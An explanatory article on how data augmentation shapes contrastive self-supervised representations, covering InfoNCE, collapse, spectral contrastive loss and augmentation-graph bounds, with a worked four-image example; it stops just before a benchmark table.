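# How data augmentation shapes contrastive representations, and when it biases them

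## How contrastive learning uses augmented data, and what biased features are

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network receives altered copies of photographs, sound clips or sentences, and training adjusts it until copies of the same item give similar outputs and copies of different items give different ones. These outputs are lists of numbers called features, which serve as input for a later task, such as telling bird species apart, for which only a few labels may exist. *Contrastive Representation Learning* (Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton, 2020) traces the idea to the 1990s, though it became prominent in computer vision only around 2020.

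Researchers call the alterations data augmentation. Without labels, the alterations are the network's main source of information about which differences matter. If the copies of a photograph vary in colour, training pushes the network towards features that ignore colour. This helps if colour is irrelevant to a later task but hurts if the task depends on it.

### One training step

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a simple version of the whole procedure. SimCLR starts with an unaltered data point, called the original, which in this case is a photograph. A random augmentation crops the photograph, resizes the crop, distorts its colours and blurs it to produce a view. The augmentation distribution is the probability of each view given the original. Applying the augmentation twice, with new random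 choices each time, produces two views of the same photograph, which together form a positive pair.

An encoder, the network kept after training, turns each view into a vector of 2,048 features. A small projection head, discarded after training, reduces that vector to 128 numbers for computing the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A batch of $N$ photographs yields $2N$ views. For any one view, the other view of the same photograph is its positive, and the remaining $2(N-1)$ views are its negatives. With 8,192 photographs in a batch, each view has 16,382 negatives.

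The loss is a form of InfoNCE, which comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They used it, among other things, to predict upcoming stretches of speech from earlier ones. Write $z$ for the output on one view, $z^+$ for the output on its positive partner and $z_1^-, \dots, z_M^-$ for the outputs on the negatives. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_k^-)/\tau)}.$$

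Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The numerator grows as the positive pair becomes more similar, and the sum in the denominator grows as the view becomes more similar to the negatives. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true partner among the $M+1$ candidates. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect this probability. Suppose the positive partner has similarity 0.8 and there is one negative, with similarity 0.2. The partner's probability is then about 0.77 at $\tau = 0.5$ and more than 0.99 at $\tau = 0.1$.

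Van den Oord and colleagues also worked out which scores make the loss as small as possible. Applied to views, their result is that the best score for a pair is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x, x^+)}{p(x)\,p(x^+)},$$

the probability of drawing the two views as a positive pair, divided by the probability of drawing them together by chance. Nothing in this ratio depends on the network or on any later task. The originals and the augmentation distribution fix it completely, and the encoder can only approximate it more or less well.

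With very many negatives the loss takes a simpler form. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that, after subtracting $\log M$, it approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\right],$$

where $f$ gives outputs of length one. The first term rewards alignment and is smallest when both views in every positive pair have the same output. A feature that takes the same value on every view of an original has the property called invariance. The second term rewards uniformity, an even spread of outputs over the sphere.

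Neither term determines which originals end up near each other. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) constructs positive pairs for which the features have perfect alignment and perfect uniformity but still do no better than guessing on the later task. The paper attributes contrastive learning's usually better results to overlap, where two different originals can produce the same view. For example, close crops of two different cars may both show little more than a tyre, so pulling each car's views together also pulls the two cars' features together.

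### Testing features with a linear probe

Once training ends, researchers freeze the encoder and fit a linear probe, a classifier or regressor that can do no more than take weighted sums of the features. The simplicity is deliberate. A powerful classifier could learn a great deal by itself, and its score would then reveal less about the encoder. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, a work named after its variant of the contrastive loss, define the linear probe error as

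$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \min_{B} \Pr\left[y(\bar{x}) \neq \bar{g}_{f,B}(\bar{x})\right].$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is an original, $y(\bar{x})$ is its true class, $B$ holds the probe's weights, and $\bar{g}_{f,B}(\bar{x})$ is the class the probe predicts most often over the views of $\bar{x}$. The minimum is over all possible weights, so the definition excludes error from having too few labels to find good weights.

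The usual benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. SimCLR scored 69.3% on it in 2020 with a standard-sized encoder. *$\lambda$-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 76.0% on ImageNet for a method without negative pairs, and an average of 82.0% on eight other datasets. The encoders differ in design, so the gap between the two ImageNet scores does not measure progress in the losses alone.

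A linear probe can score poorly even when the features contain the relevant information, because it can only use weighted sums of them. When van den Oord and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise speech sounds, it got 64.6% right. A classifier with one hidden layer got 72.5% right on the same features, close to the 74.6% of a network trained with labels from the start.

### Collapse, and two losses without negative pairs

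If a loss rewarded only the similarity of positive pairs, a model could minimize it by giving every input the same output, which would be useless. This is called collapse. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) describes it as a loss of structure in the features until distinct inputs become indistinguishable. The negatives in InfoNCE penalize collapse. If all outputs are equal, every candidate in the multiple-choice question is equally likely, so the right one gets a probability of only $1/(M+1)$ and the loss stays at $\log(M+1)$.

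*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) does not use negatives. Its loss has three terms. An invariance term penalises the squared distance between the two outputs of a positive pair. A variance term penalises any output dimension whose standard deviation over the batch falls below a set value (1 in their experiments), which rules out a constant output. A covariance term pushes the covariance between each pair of dimensions towards zero, so that the dimensions cannot all carry the same information.

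*Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) reaches much the same end with a single table of correlations. It takes a batch of positive pairs and correlates every output dimension on the first views with every output dimension on the second views. The loss pushes the diagonal entries towards one, so that each dimension agrees with itself across views, and the other entries towards zero, so that different dimensions do not duplicate each other. A constant output has no variation to correlate, so it cannot produce the ones. Both parts of the loss matter. In a shortened training run, the full loss gave 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the diagonal part alone 57.3%, and the off-diagonal part alone 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

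Much of the field has since moved on from contrastive methods. *You Don't Need Strong Assumptions* (2026) reports that leading vision models such as DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 build on self-distillation. In self-distillation, a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on a different view of the same image. These models do not use negatives, but they still depend on views, so the choice of alterations remains an issue.

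Negatives do not fully prevent a partial form of collapse, called dimensional collapse, in which the outputs still differ from one another but occupy only some of the available dimensions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that the outputs did not vary along several of their 128 dimensions. They identified two causes. The first is strong augmentation. In a linear network, if the augmentation adds more variance along some direction than the data have there, the weights for that direction shrink towards zero. The second is that networks with several layers tend towards solutions that use few dimensions, even when augmentation is mild.

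Collapse is still a practical problem. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *SADL* that half of their training runs collapsed even though the loss constrained the final outputs, and that none did once they added a constraint on the encoder itself. Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) point out in *IConE* that existing methods prevent collapse by comparing the items in a batch, which becomes unreliable when memory limits force small batches, as with large biomedical images.

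### Eigenvectors and eigenvalues

Much of the theory of augmentation uses eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. For example, if there are two views, and each has itself as its positive partner nine times in ten and the other view one time in ten, then multiplying by the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) replaces a function's value at each view with the function's average over that view's partners. The matrix leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so that vector has eigenvalue 1, and turns (1, −1) into (0.8, −0.8), so that vector has eigenvalue 0.8.

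With many or infinitely many views, the vector becomes a function that assigns a number to each view. A function is an eigenfunction if averaging it over positive partners only multiplies it by a constant, called its eigenvalue. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression*, show that the eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 1 and that the constant function always has eigenvalue 1. A function with an eigenvalue near 1 hardly changes between views of the same original, while averaging reduces a function with an eigenvalue near 0 almost to zero.

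### What makes features biased

Zhai and colleagues split the error of a linear probe into estimation error and approximation error. Estimation error comes from fitting the probe to a limited number of labelled examples, and it vanishes as the number of labels grows. Approximation error is the distance between the target function, which the task requires, and the closest function the probe can build from the features. It may remain no matter how much data anyone collects.

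Features are biased for a task when the augmentation, rather than a shortage of data or labels, prevents a linear probe from expressing the task's target from them. In principle, we can test for this by checking that the error remains when we add data and labels but disappears when we change the augmentation. An encoder with too few features is a mixed case. Zhai and colleagues prove that the best encoder with $d$ features consists of the $d$ eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, so the encoder's size determines how many functions fit and the augmentation determines which ones come first.

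Whether features are biased depends on the task. Features that ignore colour may work well for recognising chairs but be of little use for judging whether fruit is ripe. Similarly, van den Oord and colleagues note that networks trained with labels to classify images tend to learn features that lack information about colour and the number of objects, both of which matter for writing captions.

The word "bias" has at least three other meanings in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

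In statistics, an estimator is biased if its average over repeated samples differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) applies a related idea to contrastive learning, where the average feature over one image's augmented views is used in place of the average over its whole class. The paper calls the gap between these two averages a bias. Among six sets of augmentations, SimCLR's default had the smallest gap and the highest accuracy. But the gap depends on which classes are chosen, so features with a small gap for object types may or may not be able to express colour.

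Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and its training to produce some functions rather than others that fit equally well. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, trained different encoders on an artificial task with the same augmentations and loss. A linear encoder allowed 99.5% accuracy on the downstream task and a two-layer network only 74.1%, although the two-layer network had the lower contrastive loss. So even when the augmentations allow a good solution, whether training finds it can depend on the encoder's architecture.

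The third meaning is unfairness to groups of people, as when a system makes more errors for one group than for another. In a related usage, a dataset is biased if it contains misleading correlations. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022) addresses that problem, and the name of its remedy, FairKL, suggests that the two usages are closely related. Biased features might well cause unfairness, for instance if an augmentation erases a detail that matters mainly for one group, but they can also ruin a task that has nothing to do with people.

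### An example with four images

Suppose there are only four images, all equally likely: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. To make a view, copy the image, flip its colour with probability $p$ and, independently, flip its shape with probability $q$. The two views in a positive pair get separate flips. For the red circle, the augmentation distribution is:

| View | Probability given the red circle |
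|---|---|
| Red circle | $(1-p)(1-q)$ |
| Blue circle | $p(1-q)$ |
| Red square | $(1-p)q$ |
| Blue square | $pq$ |

The two possible tasks are to name the original's colour and to name its shape. With $p = 0$ the colour stays the same, with $p = 1/2$ a coin toss decides it, and with $p = 1$ every view has the wrong colour. If $p$ and $q$ both lie strictly between 0 and 1, any of the four images can produce any of the four views, so even the red circle can produce the blue square. Saunshi et al. and Zhai et al. study larger examples of this kind, in which the originals are long strings of plus and minus ones and the augmentation shrinks, masks or flips some of the entries.

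### What each kind of evidence can show

The error bound of Zhai and colleagues holds for any encoder design, but it assumes that the target changes little between views and that the probe uses features averaged over all the views of an original. In practice, people usually skip the averaging. They also cannot determine from a theorem alone whether a given set of photographs meets its assumptions.

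Finding the cause of a failure requires changing one thing while holding the rest fixed. Chen and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of each augmentation separately, but ImageNet photographs vary in size, so every run had to include cropping. They therefore cropped both views and applied the augmentation under test to only one of them. This asymmetric design lowered the scores, but it let them compare augmentations under the same conditions. Such results hold for the data, encoder and tasks in the experiment, and may not hold for hospital scans or satellite images.

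Studies of features in use provide some of this missing information by showing which failures occur with the data and tasks that people care about. They usually give weaker evidence about causes, because encoders in use tend to differ in their training data, architecture and loss as well as their augmentations, and any of these could explain why one fails.

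## Theorems on the augmentation graph

Contrastive training uses no labels, so any guarantee about a later classification task has to assume some relation between positive pairs and classes. Early proofs assumed that the two views in a pair are independent given the class, which is implausible for two crops of one photograph. HaoChen and colleagues instead considered the augmentation graph, whose nodes are views, and assumed that views of the same class have strong links to each other and weak links to views of other classes.

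### Why earlier proofs do not cover crops of one photograph

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, proved an early guarantee for contrastive features. In their model, a positive pair arises by picking a hidden class, such as dogs, and then drawing two images from that class independently. The pair might be a poodle in a park and a bulldog on a beach. Let $L_{\text{un}}(f)$ be the contrastive loss of an encoder $f$ with one negative per pair. Let $L_{\text{sup}}(f)$ be the average loss of a probe that tells two classes apart using each class's mean feature vector as its weights. If $\tau$ is the probability that two randomly chosen classes coincide, then

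$$L_{\text{sup}}(f) \le \frac{L_{\text{un}}(f) - \tau}{1 - \tau}.$$

The key step in the proof is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The contrastive loss compares a view $x$ with one random partner $x^+$. Replacing $f(x^+)$ by its average, with $x$ held fixed, never increases the loss. Since the two images are independent given the class, this average is the class mean, which the probe uses.

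With crops, the partners of $x$ all come from the same photograph. If $x$ shows the ear of a black poodle on a red sofa, its partners show other parts of that poodle and that sofa, and their average is far from the average dog. Jensen's inequality still holds, but it now gives a result about telling photographs apart, which isn't a useful task.

*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) acknowledges that augmented pairs remain dependent within an ordinary class, but argues that independence is still plausible within finer hidden classes, such as a specific type of car. Using finer classes increases their number. *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models* (Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu, 2020) shows that if some hidden variable makes the two views independent, an encoder needs at most as many features as the variable has values. For crops, the only obvious variable of this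 kind is the original photograph, so the bound would be one feature per photograph.

Tosh and colleagues also prove a guarantee that assumes redundancy, meaning that either view alone predicts the label nearly as well as both together. Crops may well satisfy this, but redundancy by itself does not imply that a few features are enough. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (2020) studies encoders that predict one view from the other, and its simplest proof assumes that the two views have zero covariance given the label. Two crops of the same poodle photo share the dog's colour, the lighting and the sofa, so their covariance given the label is far from zero.

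### The graph and its matrix

Write $\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})$ for the augmentation distribution. HaoChen and colleagues give the edge between views $x$ and $x'$ the weight

$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})\,\mathcal{A}(x' \mid \bar{x})\right],$$

which is the probability that a random positive pair consists of $x$ and $x'$. The weights of all ordered pairs sum to 1. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog usually have weight zero, because no photograph produces both. Two nearly identical patches of grey fur may have a positive weight even if they came from different animals.

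The total weight at a node, $w_x = \sum_{x'} w_{xx'}$, is the probability that a random view is $x$. Dividing by these totals gives the normalised adjacency matrix $\bar{A}$, with entries

$$\bar{A}_{xx'} = \frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}}.$$

The division keeps common views from dominating. It also relates the matrix to the quantities in the previous section, since each entry is the InfoNCE ratio $p(x,x^+)/(p(x)p(x^+))$ multiplied by $\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$. $\bar{A}$ has the same eigenvalues as the operator that averages over positive partners, and an eigenvector's entry at $x$ is $\sqrt{w_x}$ times the corresponding eigenfunction's value at $x$.

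The graph contains every possible view of every possible original, not just those in a training set. A graph built from a training set would be almost empty, since two training photographs rarely produce the same view. HaoChen and colleagues take the number of views $N$ to be finite but exponentially large, and $N$ does not appear in their bounds.

### From the matrix to a loss

Spectral clustering, an older method for splitting a graph into groups, describes each node by its entries in the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that represents the graph. HaoChen and colleagues wanted a network to produce these descriptions without writing out the matrix.

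They start from a matrix $F$ with one row $u_x$ of $k$ numbers for each view and choose it to minimise

$$\left\lVert \bar{A} - FF^\top \right\rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of squared differences between the entries of $\bar{A}$ and $FF^\top$. A product $FF^\top$ cannot have negative eigenvalues. Neither can $\bar{A}$, because, as Saunshi and colleagues note, it is itself the product of a matrix and its transpose. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem on low-rank approximation, the best $FF^\top$ keeps the $k$ largest eigenvalues $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_k$ of $\bar{A}$ and drops the rest. If $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the corresponding eigenvectors, the solutions are

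$$F = \left[\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,v_1, \dots, \sqrt{\gamma_k}\,v_k\right]R,$$

where $R$ is any rotation or reflection.

No computer could store a matrix with a row for every possible view. So let a network produce the rows by setting $u_x = \sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$. The sum of squares becomes

$$\sum_{x,x'}\left(\frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}} - \sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}\,f(x)^\top f(x')\right)^2.$$

Expanding the square gives three sums:

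$$\sum_{x,x'}\frac{w_{xx'}^2}{w_xw_{x'}} \;-\; 2\sum_{x,x'}w_{xx'}\,f(x)^\top f(x') \;+\; \sum_{x,x'}w_xw_{x'}\left(f(x)^\top f(x')\right)^2.$$

The sum on the left does not involve $f$, so training can ignore it. In the middle, $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of a positive pair, so the sum is an average over positive pairs. On the right, $w_xw_{x'}$ is the probability of drawing two views independently, so that sum is an average over negative pairs. What remains is the spectral contrastive loss, written here with $\langle a, b\rangle$ for $a^\top b$:

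$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x^-}\left[\langle f(x), f(x^-)\rangle^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{x,x^+}\left[\langle f(x), f(x^+)\rangle\right].$$

A batch of views is enough to estimate both averages, without computing any edge weights. The loss resembles SimCLR's, but has an average of squares in place of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The square pushes the outputs for unrelated views towards right angles rather than opposite directions. Several other losses lead to the same features.

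The network's features differ from the eigenvectors by the factors $\sqrt{w_x}$ and $\sqrt{\gamma_i}$ and by the rotation $R$. None of these affects the best linear probe. Suppose $\tilde{F} = SFQ$, where $S$ multiplies each row by a positive number $s_x$ and $Q$ is any invertible matrix. If a probe with weights $B$ works on $F$, use weights $Q^{-1}B$ on $\tilde{F}$. The class scores for view $x$ are then

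$$s_x u_x^\top Q\,Q^{-1}B = s_x\,u_x^\top B.$$

All the scores for $x$ are multiplied by the same positive factor, so the highest-scoring class does not change. This argument applies when the probe's weights can be any size. In practice, people fit probes to limited data and often penalise large weights, in which case the scale of a feature matters.

### The four images worked out

The augmentation graph for the red and blue circles and squares from the previous section is small enough to solve by hand. Augmentation flips colour with probability $p$ and shape with probability $q$. Here $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.05$, so views often have the wrong colour but rarely the wrong shape.

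Two views of one original differ in colour if exactly one of the two colour flips happens, which has probability $2p(1-p) = 0.48$. They differ in shape with probability $2q(1-q) = 0.095$. All four views are equally common, so each row of $\bar{A}$ simply lists the probabilities of the possible partners. For the red circle these are:

| Partner of the red circle | Probability |
|---|---|
| Red circle | 0.905 × 0.52 = 0.4706 |
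| Blue circle | 0.905 × 0.48 = 0.4344 |
| Red square | 0.095 × 0.52 = 0.0494 |
| Blue square | 0.095 × 0.48 = 0.0456 |

The other rows have the same four numbers in a different order. With the views in the order of the table, the constant vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1. The shape vector (1, 1, −1, −1) has eigenvalue $0.4706 + 0.4344 - 0.0494 - 0.0456 = 0.81$, or $(1-2q)^2$ in general. The colour vector (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue $(1-2p)^2 = 0.04$. The remaining eigenvector, (1, −1, −1, 1), separates the red circle and blue square from the other two views. Its eigenvalue is the product of the shape and colour eigenvalues, 0.0324.

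An encoder with two features therefore learns the constant and shape. A probe on these features can predict the shape of any view, but it predicts colour no better than chance, since red and blue circles have identical features. More data and more labels would not help, so the features are biased for the colour task. With $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.4$ instead, but the same images, loss and encoder, the features keep colour and lose shape.

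A third feature brings colour back. Up to rotation, the features are then:

| View | Constant | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Red square | 1 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| Blue square | 1 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

The numbers 0.9 and 0.2 are the square roots of the eigenvalues. A probe can undo the scaling by giving colour a weight 4.5 times as large as it would give shape, but a penalty on large weights, or a little noise in the features, would hurt colour much more than shape. No probe can name the original's colour from a single view more than 60% of the time, because a view has the wrong colour 40% of the time. The linear probe error uses a majority vote over views, and a vote over 101 independent views would be right about 98% of the time.

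The calculation follows one by Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) in *Connect, Not Collapse*. Their four inputs are a sketch and a photo of a clock, and a sketch and a photo of a butterfly. They ask whether a probe trained only on labelled sketches also works on photos. With three features, the probe gets every photo right if the augmentation is most likely to change neither the object nor the medium and least likely to change both. If the augmentation is instead more likely to change both than to change only the medium, the feature for the object can drop out, and the probe then gets every photo wrong. Independent flips cannot cause this failure, because two views of the same original always agree in shape at least half the time.

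*Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) uses a similar graph for data in which a misleading attribute, such as the background, accompanies the one that matters. The learned features also encode each attribute as plus or minus the square root of its eigenvalue. If the augmentation links images with the same background more strongly than images of the same object, the background dominates the features.

### Clusters, conductance and the bound

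Real graphs are too large to solve like this, so HaoChen and colleagues describe them by how easily they fall apart. For a set $S$ of views, the conductance is

$$\phi(S) = \Pr\left[x^+ \notin S \mid x \in S\right],$$

the probability that a view in $S$ has its positive partner outside $S$. In terms of edges, it is the share of the total weight at the nodes in $S$ that leads out of $S$. In the four-image graph, the set of circles has conductance 0.095 and the set of red images 0.48.

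The sparsest $i$-partition splits the views into $i$ non-empty sets so that the largest conductance among them is as small as possible, and $\rho_i$ is that conductance. For the four images, the best split into two sets separates the circles from the squares, so $\rho_2 = 0.095$. Any split into three sets isolates a single image, whose partner is a different image with probability 0.53, so $\rho_3 = 0.53$. The jump from 0.095 to 0.53 indicates that the graph has two clusters and that splitting either one would break many links.

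The theorem needs three assumptions.

The graph must have few clusters. Formally, $\rho_{m+1} \ge \rho$ for some $m$, so any split into more than $m$ sets has at least one set with conductance $\rho$ or more. So $\rho$ measures how well connected each cluster is. The clusters may be finer than the classes of the task. For example, each dog breed can form its own cluster when the task is to tell dogs from cats, and nobody has to know the exact number of breeds.

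The labelling error $\alpha$, the probability that a view no longer shows the class of its original, must be small. More precisely, some classifier must be able to identify the original's class from a single view with an error of at most $\alpha$. HaoChen and colleagues expect $\alpha$ to be extremely small for collections like ImageNet, because a husky and a Birman cat hardly ever produce the same view. Shen and colleagues are less sure, because common settings allow crops with as little as 8% of the image, and a patch of fur can be hard to assign to one class.

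The encoder must be able to represent at least one function that minimises the loss over all possible views.

Suppose that the task has $r$ classes and the encoder has $k \ge 2r$ features. Then the linear probe error of the encoder that minimises the loss satisfies

$$\mathcal{E}(f) \le \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}^2}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides a constant factor and a logarithm of $k$. If $k > 2m$, the bound is of order $\alpha/\rho^2$.

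If we ignore the hidden factors, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.1$ give an error of at most 10%. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.03 raises the ratio above 1, so the bound is useless even though only one view in a thousand is misleading. If $\alpha = 0$ and $\rho$ is positive, the probe makes no errors. Stronger augmentation tends to raise $\rho$, because more originals of the same class come to share views, but it eventually raises $\alpha$ too. If originals share no views, each is its own cluster and $\rho_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}$ is zero for any encoder of realistic size.

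Zhang and colleagues measure connectivity differently. Their bounds use either the graph's radius or its two largest eigenvalues, and they too find that closer connections narrow the gap between training and downstream performance.

HaoChen and colleagues relate their assumption to independence using a random walk on the graph, which moves from a view to a random positive partner, then to a partner of that view, and so on. Earlier proofs needed the starting view and the view after one step to be independent given the class. Their theorem allows the walk to take many steps before its position is nearly independent of where in the class it started, as long as this probably happens before the walk enters another class. Two very different images of French bulldogs need not share a view if a chain of other French bulldog images links them.

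### Why the bound holds for two classes

The proof is short when there are two classes and all $N$ views are equally likely. Let $g$ be the best classifier of single views, and let $\vec{g}$ be the vector of its predictions, each 0 or 1, on the $N$ views. We want to show that a weighted sum of the top $k$ eigenvectors is close to $\vec{g}$.

Let $L = I - \bar{A}$. This matrix, called the normalised Laplacian, has the same eigenvectors as $\bar{A}$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i = 1 - \gamma_i$. It has a useful property:

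$$\vec{g}^\top L\,\vec{g} = \frac{N}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,x^+}\left[(\vec{g}_x - \vec{g}_{x^+})^2\right].$$

The expectation on the right is the probability that $g$ labels the two views in a positive pair differently. If it does, it must mislabel at least one of them, and it mislabels each with probability at most $\alpha$. The expectation is therefore at most $2\alpha$, so $\vec{g}^\top L\,\vec{g} \le N\alpha$.

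Next, divide $\vec{g}$ into a part that the top $k$ eigenvectors can express and a remainder $\vec{g}_\perp$ that they cannot. The remainder consists only of eigenvectors for which $L$ has an eigenvalue of at least $\lambda_{k+1}$, so

$$\lambda_{k+1}\,\lVert\vec{g}_\perp\rVert^2 \le \vec{g}^\top L\,\vec{g} \le N\alpha.$$

The mean squared error of the best weighted sum is therefore at most $\alpha/\lambda_{k+1}$. A function that seldom changes between positive partners can have only a small component along directions that change a lot between them.

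Two steps finish the proof. The first uses a higher-order version of Cheeger's inequality, a classical link between a graph's eigenvalues and its bottlenecks, to show that $\lambda_{k+1}$ is at least of order $\rho_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. This gives the square in the bound. The second bounds the classification error. The probe predicts a class by checking whether its weighted sum exceeds one half, so its squared error is at least 1/4 on every view where its prediction differs from $g$. A small mean squared error therefore allows few such views. Voting over the views of an original at most doubles the error rate, because a wrong vote requires at least half of the views to be wrong.

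HaoChen and colleagues also give a version with explicit constants. For single views, the error is at most

$$\frac{2\phi^{\hat{y}}}{\lambda_{k+1}} + 8\Delta,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is some way of labelling the views, $\phi^{\hat{y}}$ is the probability that positive partners get different labels, and $\Delta$ is the probability that a view's label differs from the class of its original. For shape in the four-image example, with two features, this comes to $2(0.095)/0.96 + 8(0.05)$, or about 0.60. The true error is 0.05. For colour the formula gives 4.2, which is no information at all, since an error rate can never exceed 1. The bound points in the right direction but is very loose, even on a graph with four nodes.

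### Data on curved surfaces

The assumptions are hard to check for photographs, so HaoChen and colleagues proved that they hold in a constructed example. The points in each class are drawn from a Gaussian distribution in $d'$ dimensions. A smooth map then carries them into a larger space of $d$ dimensions, much as a few factors such as pose and lighting might determine all the pixels of an image. The map may stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most $\kappa$. The augmentation adds a small amount of Gaussian noise, of typical length $\sigma$.

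The value of $\rho$ depends on the narrowest bottleneck within a class. The Cheeger constant measures this bottleneck as the smallest possible area of a cut relative to the probability on the smaller side of it. A dumbbell has a small Cheeger constant because a tiny cut through its bar separates two large ends. For separate clouds and weak noise, $\rho_{m+1}$ grows at least in proportion to $\sigma$ times the smallest Cheeger constant. In the bent Gaussian example, $\rho$ is at least of order $\sigma/(\kappa\sqrt{d})$, while $\alpha$ is smaller than one over a polynomial in $d$. With at least $2r+2$ features, the error is at most

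$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{\kappa^2}{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}\right).$$

The result holds even when the noise is much weaker than the spread of the data. It also holds when the centres of two classes are closer together than typical points within one class, where grouping points by distance would fail. Contrastive learning succeeds because it links points through chains of neighbours. But the example assumes that the clouds of points barely touch, and its noise, unlike colour distortion or cropping, doesn't disturb one kind of feature more than another.

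Li and Neuman (2025), in *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning*, object to this kind of separation. Huskies and Alaskan malamutes look so alike that their images may well lie on one continuous surface, with the boundary between the breeds running across it. They also object that HaoChen and colleagues assume, without proof, that a network can express the solution. For Gaussian noise on a single connected surface of dimension $m$, they prove that the eigenvectors of a graph built from $n$ views approach smooth functions that depend on the shape of the surface. A network can approximate such functions with a width that grows more slowly than the number of views.

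This fills a gap in the theory, but the approximation needs a lot of data. Its error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/(m+4)}$, so halving it takes about 64 times as many views on a two-dimensional surface and about 17 million times as many on a 20-dimensional one. They also sampled 4,000 points from a dumbbell shape to test how to build the graph. The leading eigenvectors revealed the bar between the two ends when the graph used the scales derived from their theory, but not when the noise level matched the other scales in the graph, as in HaoChen and colleagues' setting.

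### What changes with limited data

In practice, training uses $n_{\text{pre}}$ unlabelled originals and the probe uses $n_{\text{down}}$ labelled ones. With at least $4r+2$ and at least $2m$ features, HaoChen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\alpha\log k}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}^2} + \frac{ck}{\Delta_\gamma^2}\left(\widehat{\mathcal{R}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n_{\text{pre}}}} + \delta\right) + \frac{rC_k\sqrt{k} + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{down}}}}.$$

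Here $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available encoders can fit random noise. It usually falls as $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{pre}}}$. The factor $c$ depends on the number and size of the features. The gap $\Delta_\gamma = \gamma_{\lfloor 3k/4\rfloor} - \gamma_k$ matters because training on limited data only approximates the eigenvectors and can easily mix those with nearly equal eigenvalues.

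The term with $n_{\text{down}}$ does not depend on the complexity of the encoder, which is why, in theory, a few labels can be enough after contrastive training. But it depends on $C_k$, the largest size allowed for the probe's weights, which must be at least $2(k+1)/\gamma_k$. If the task relies on a feature with a small eigenvalue, like colour in the four-image example, the probe needs large weights and the guarantee requires many more labels.

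More data shrinks everything in the bound except the term with $\alpha$ and $\rho$ (and the $\delta$ in the brackets, which one can choose to be small). That term depends on the originals, the augmentation and the number of features, so it is the only part of the bound that could reflect biased features.

The proof relies on the encoder coming from a limited family of functions, so that what it learns on some views carries over to others. It therefore does not need to reconstruct the full graph from a training set, which would take exponentially many photographs. This restriction is a form of inductive bias, but the theorem uses only the size of the family and whether it contains a solution. It does not cover any preference the training procedure may have among equally good encoders.

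### Benchmark results from 2021

HaoChen and colleagues also trained networks with their loss, to check that it works in practice as well as on paper. They compared it with SimCLR and with SimSiam, a method without negatives, on three collections of small photographs. After 800 passes through the data, linear probes had these accuracies:

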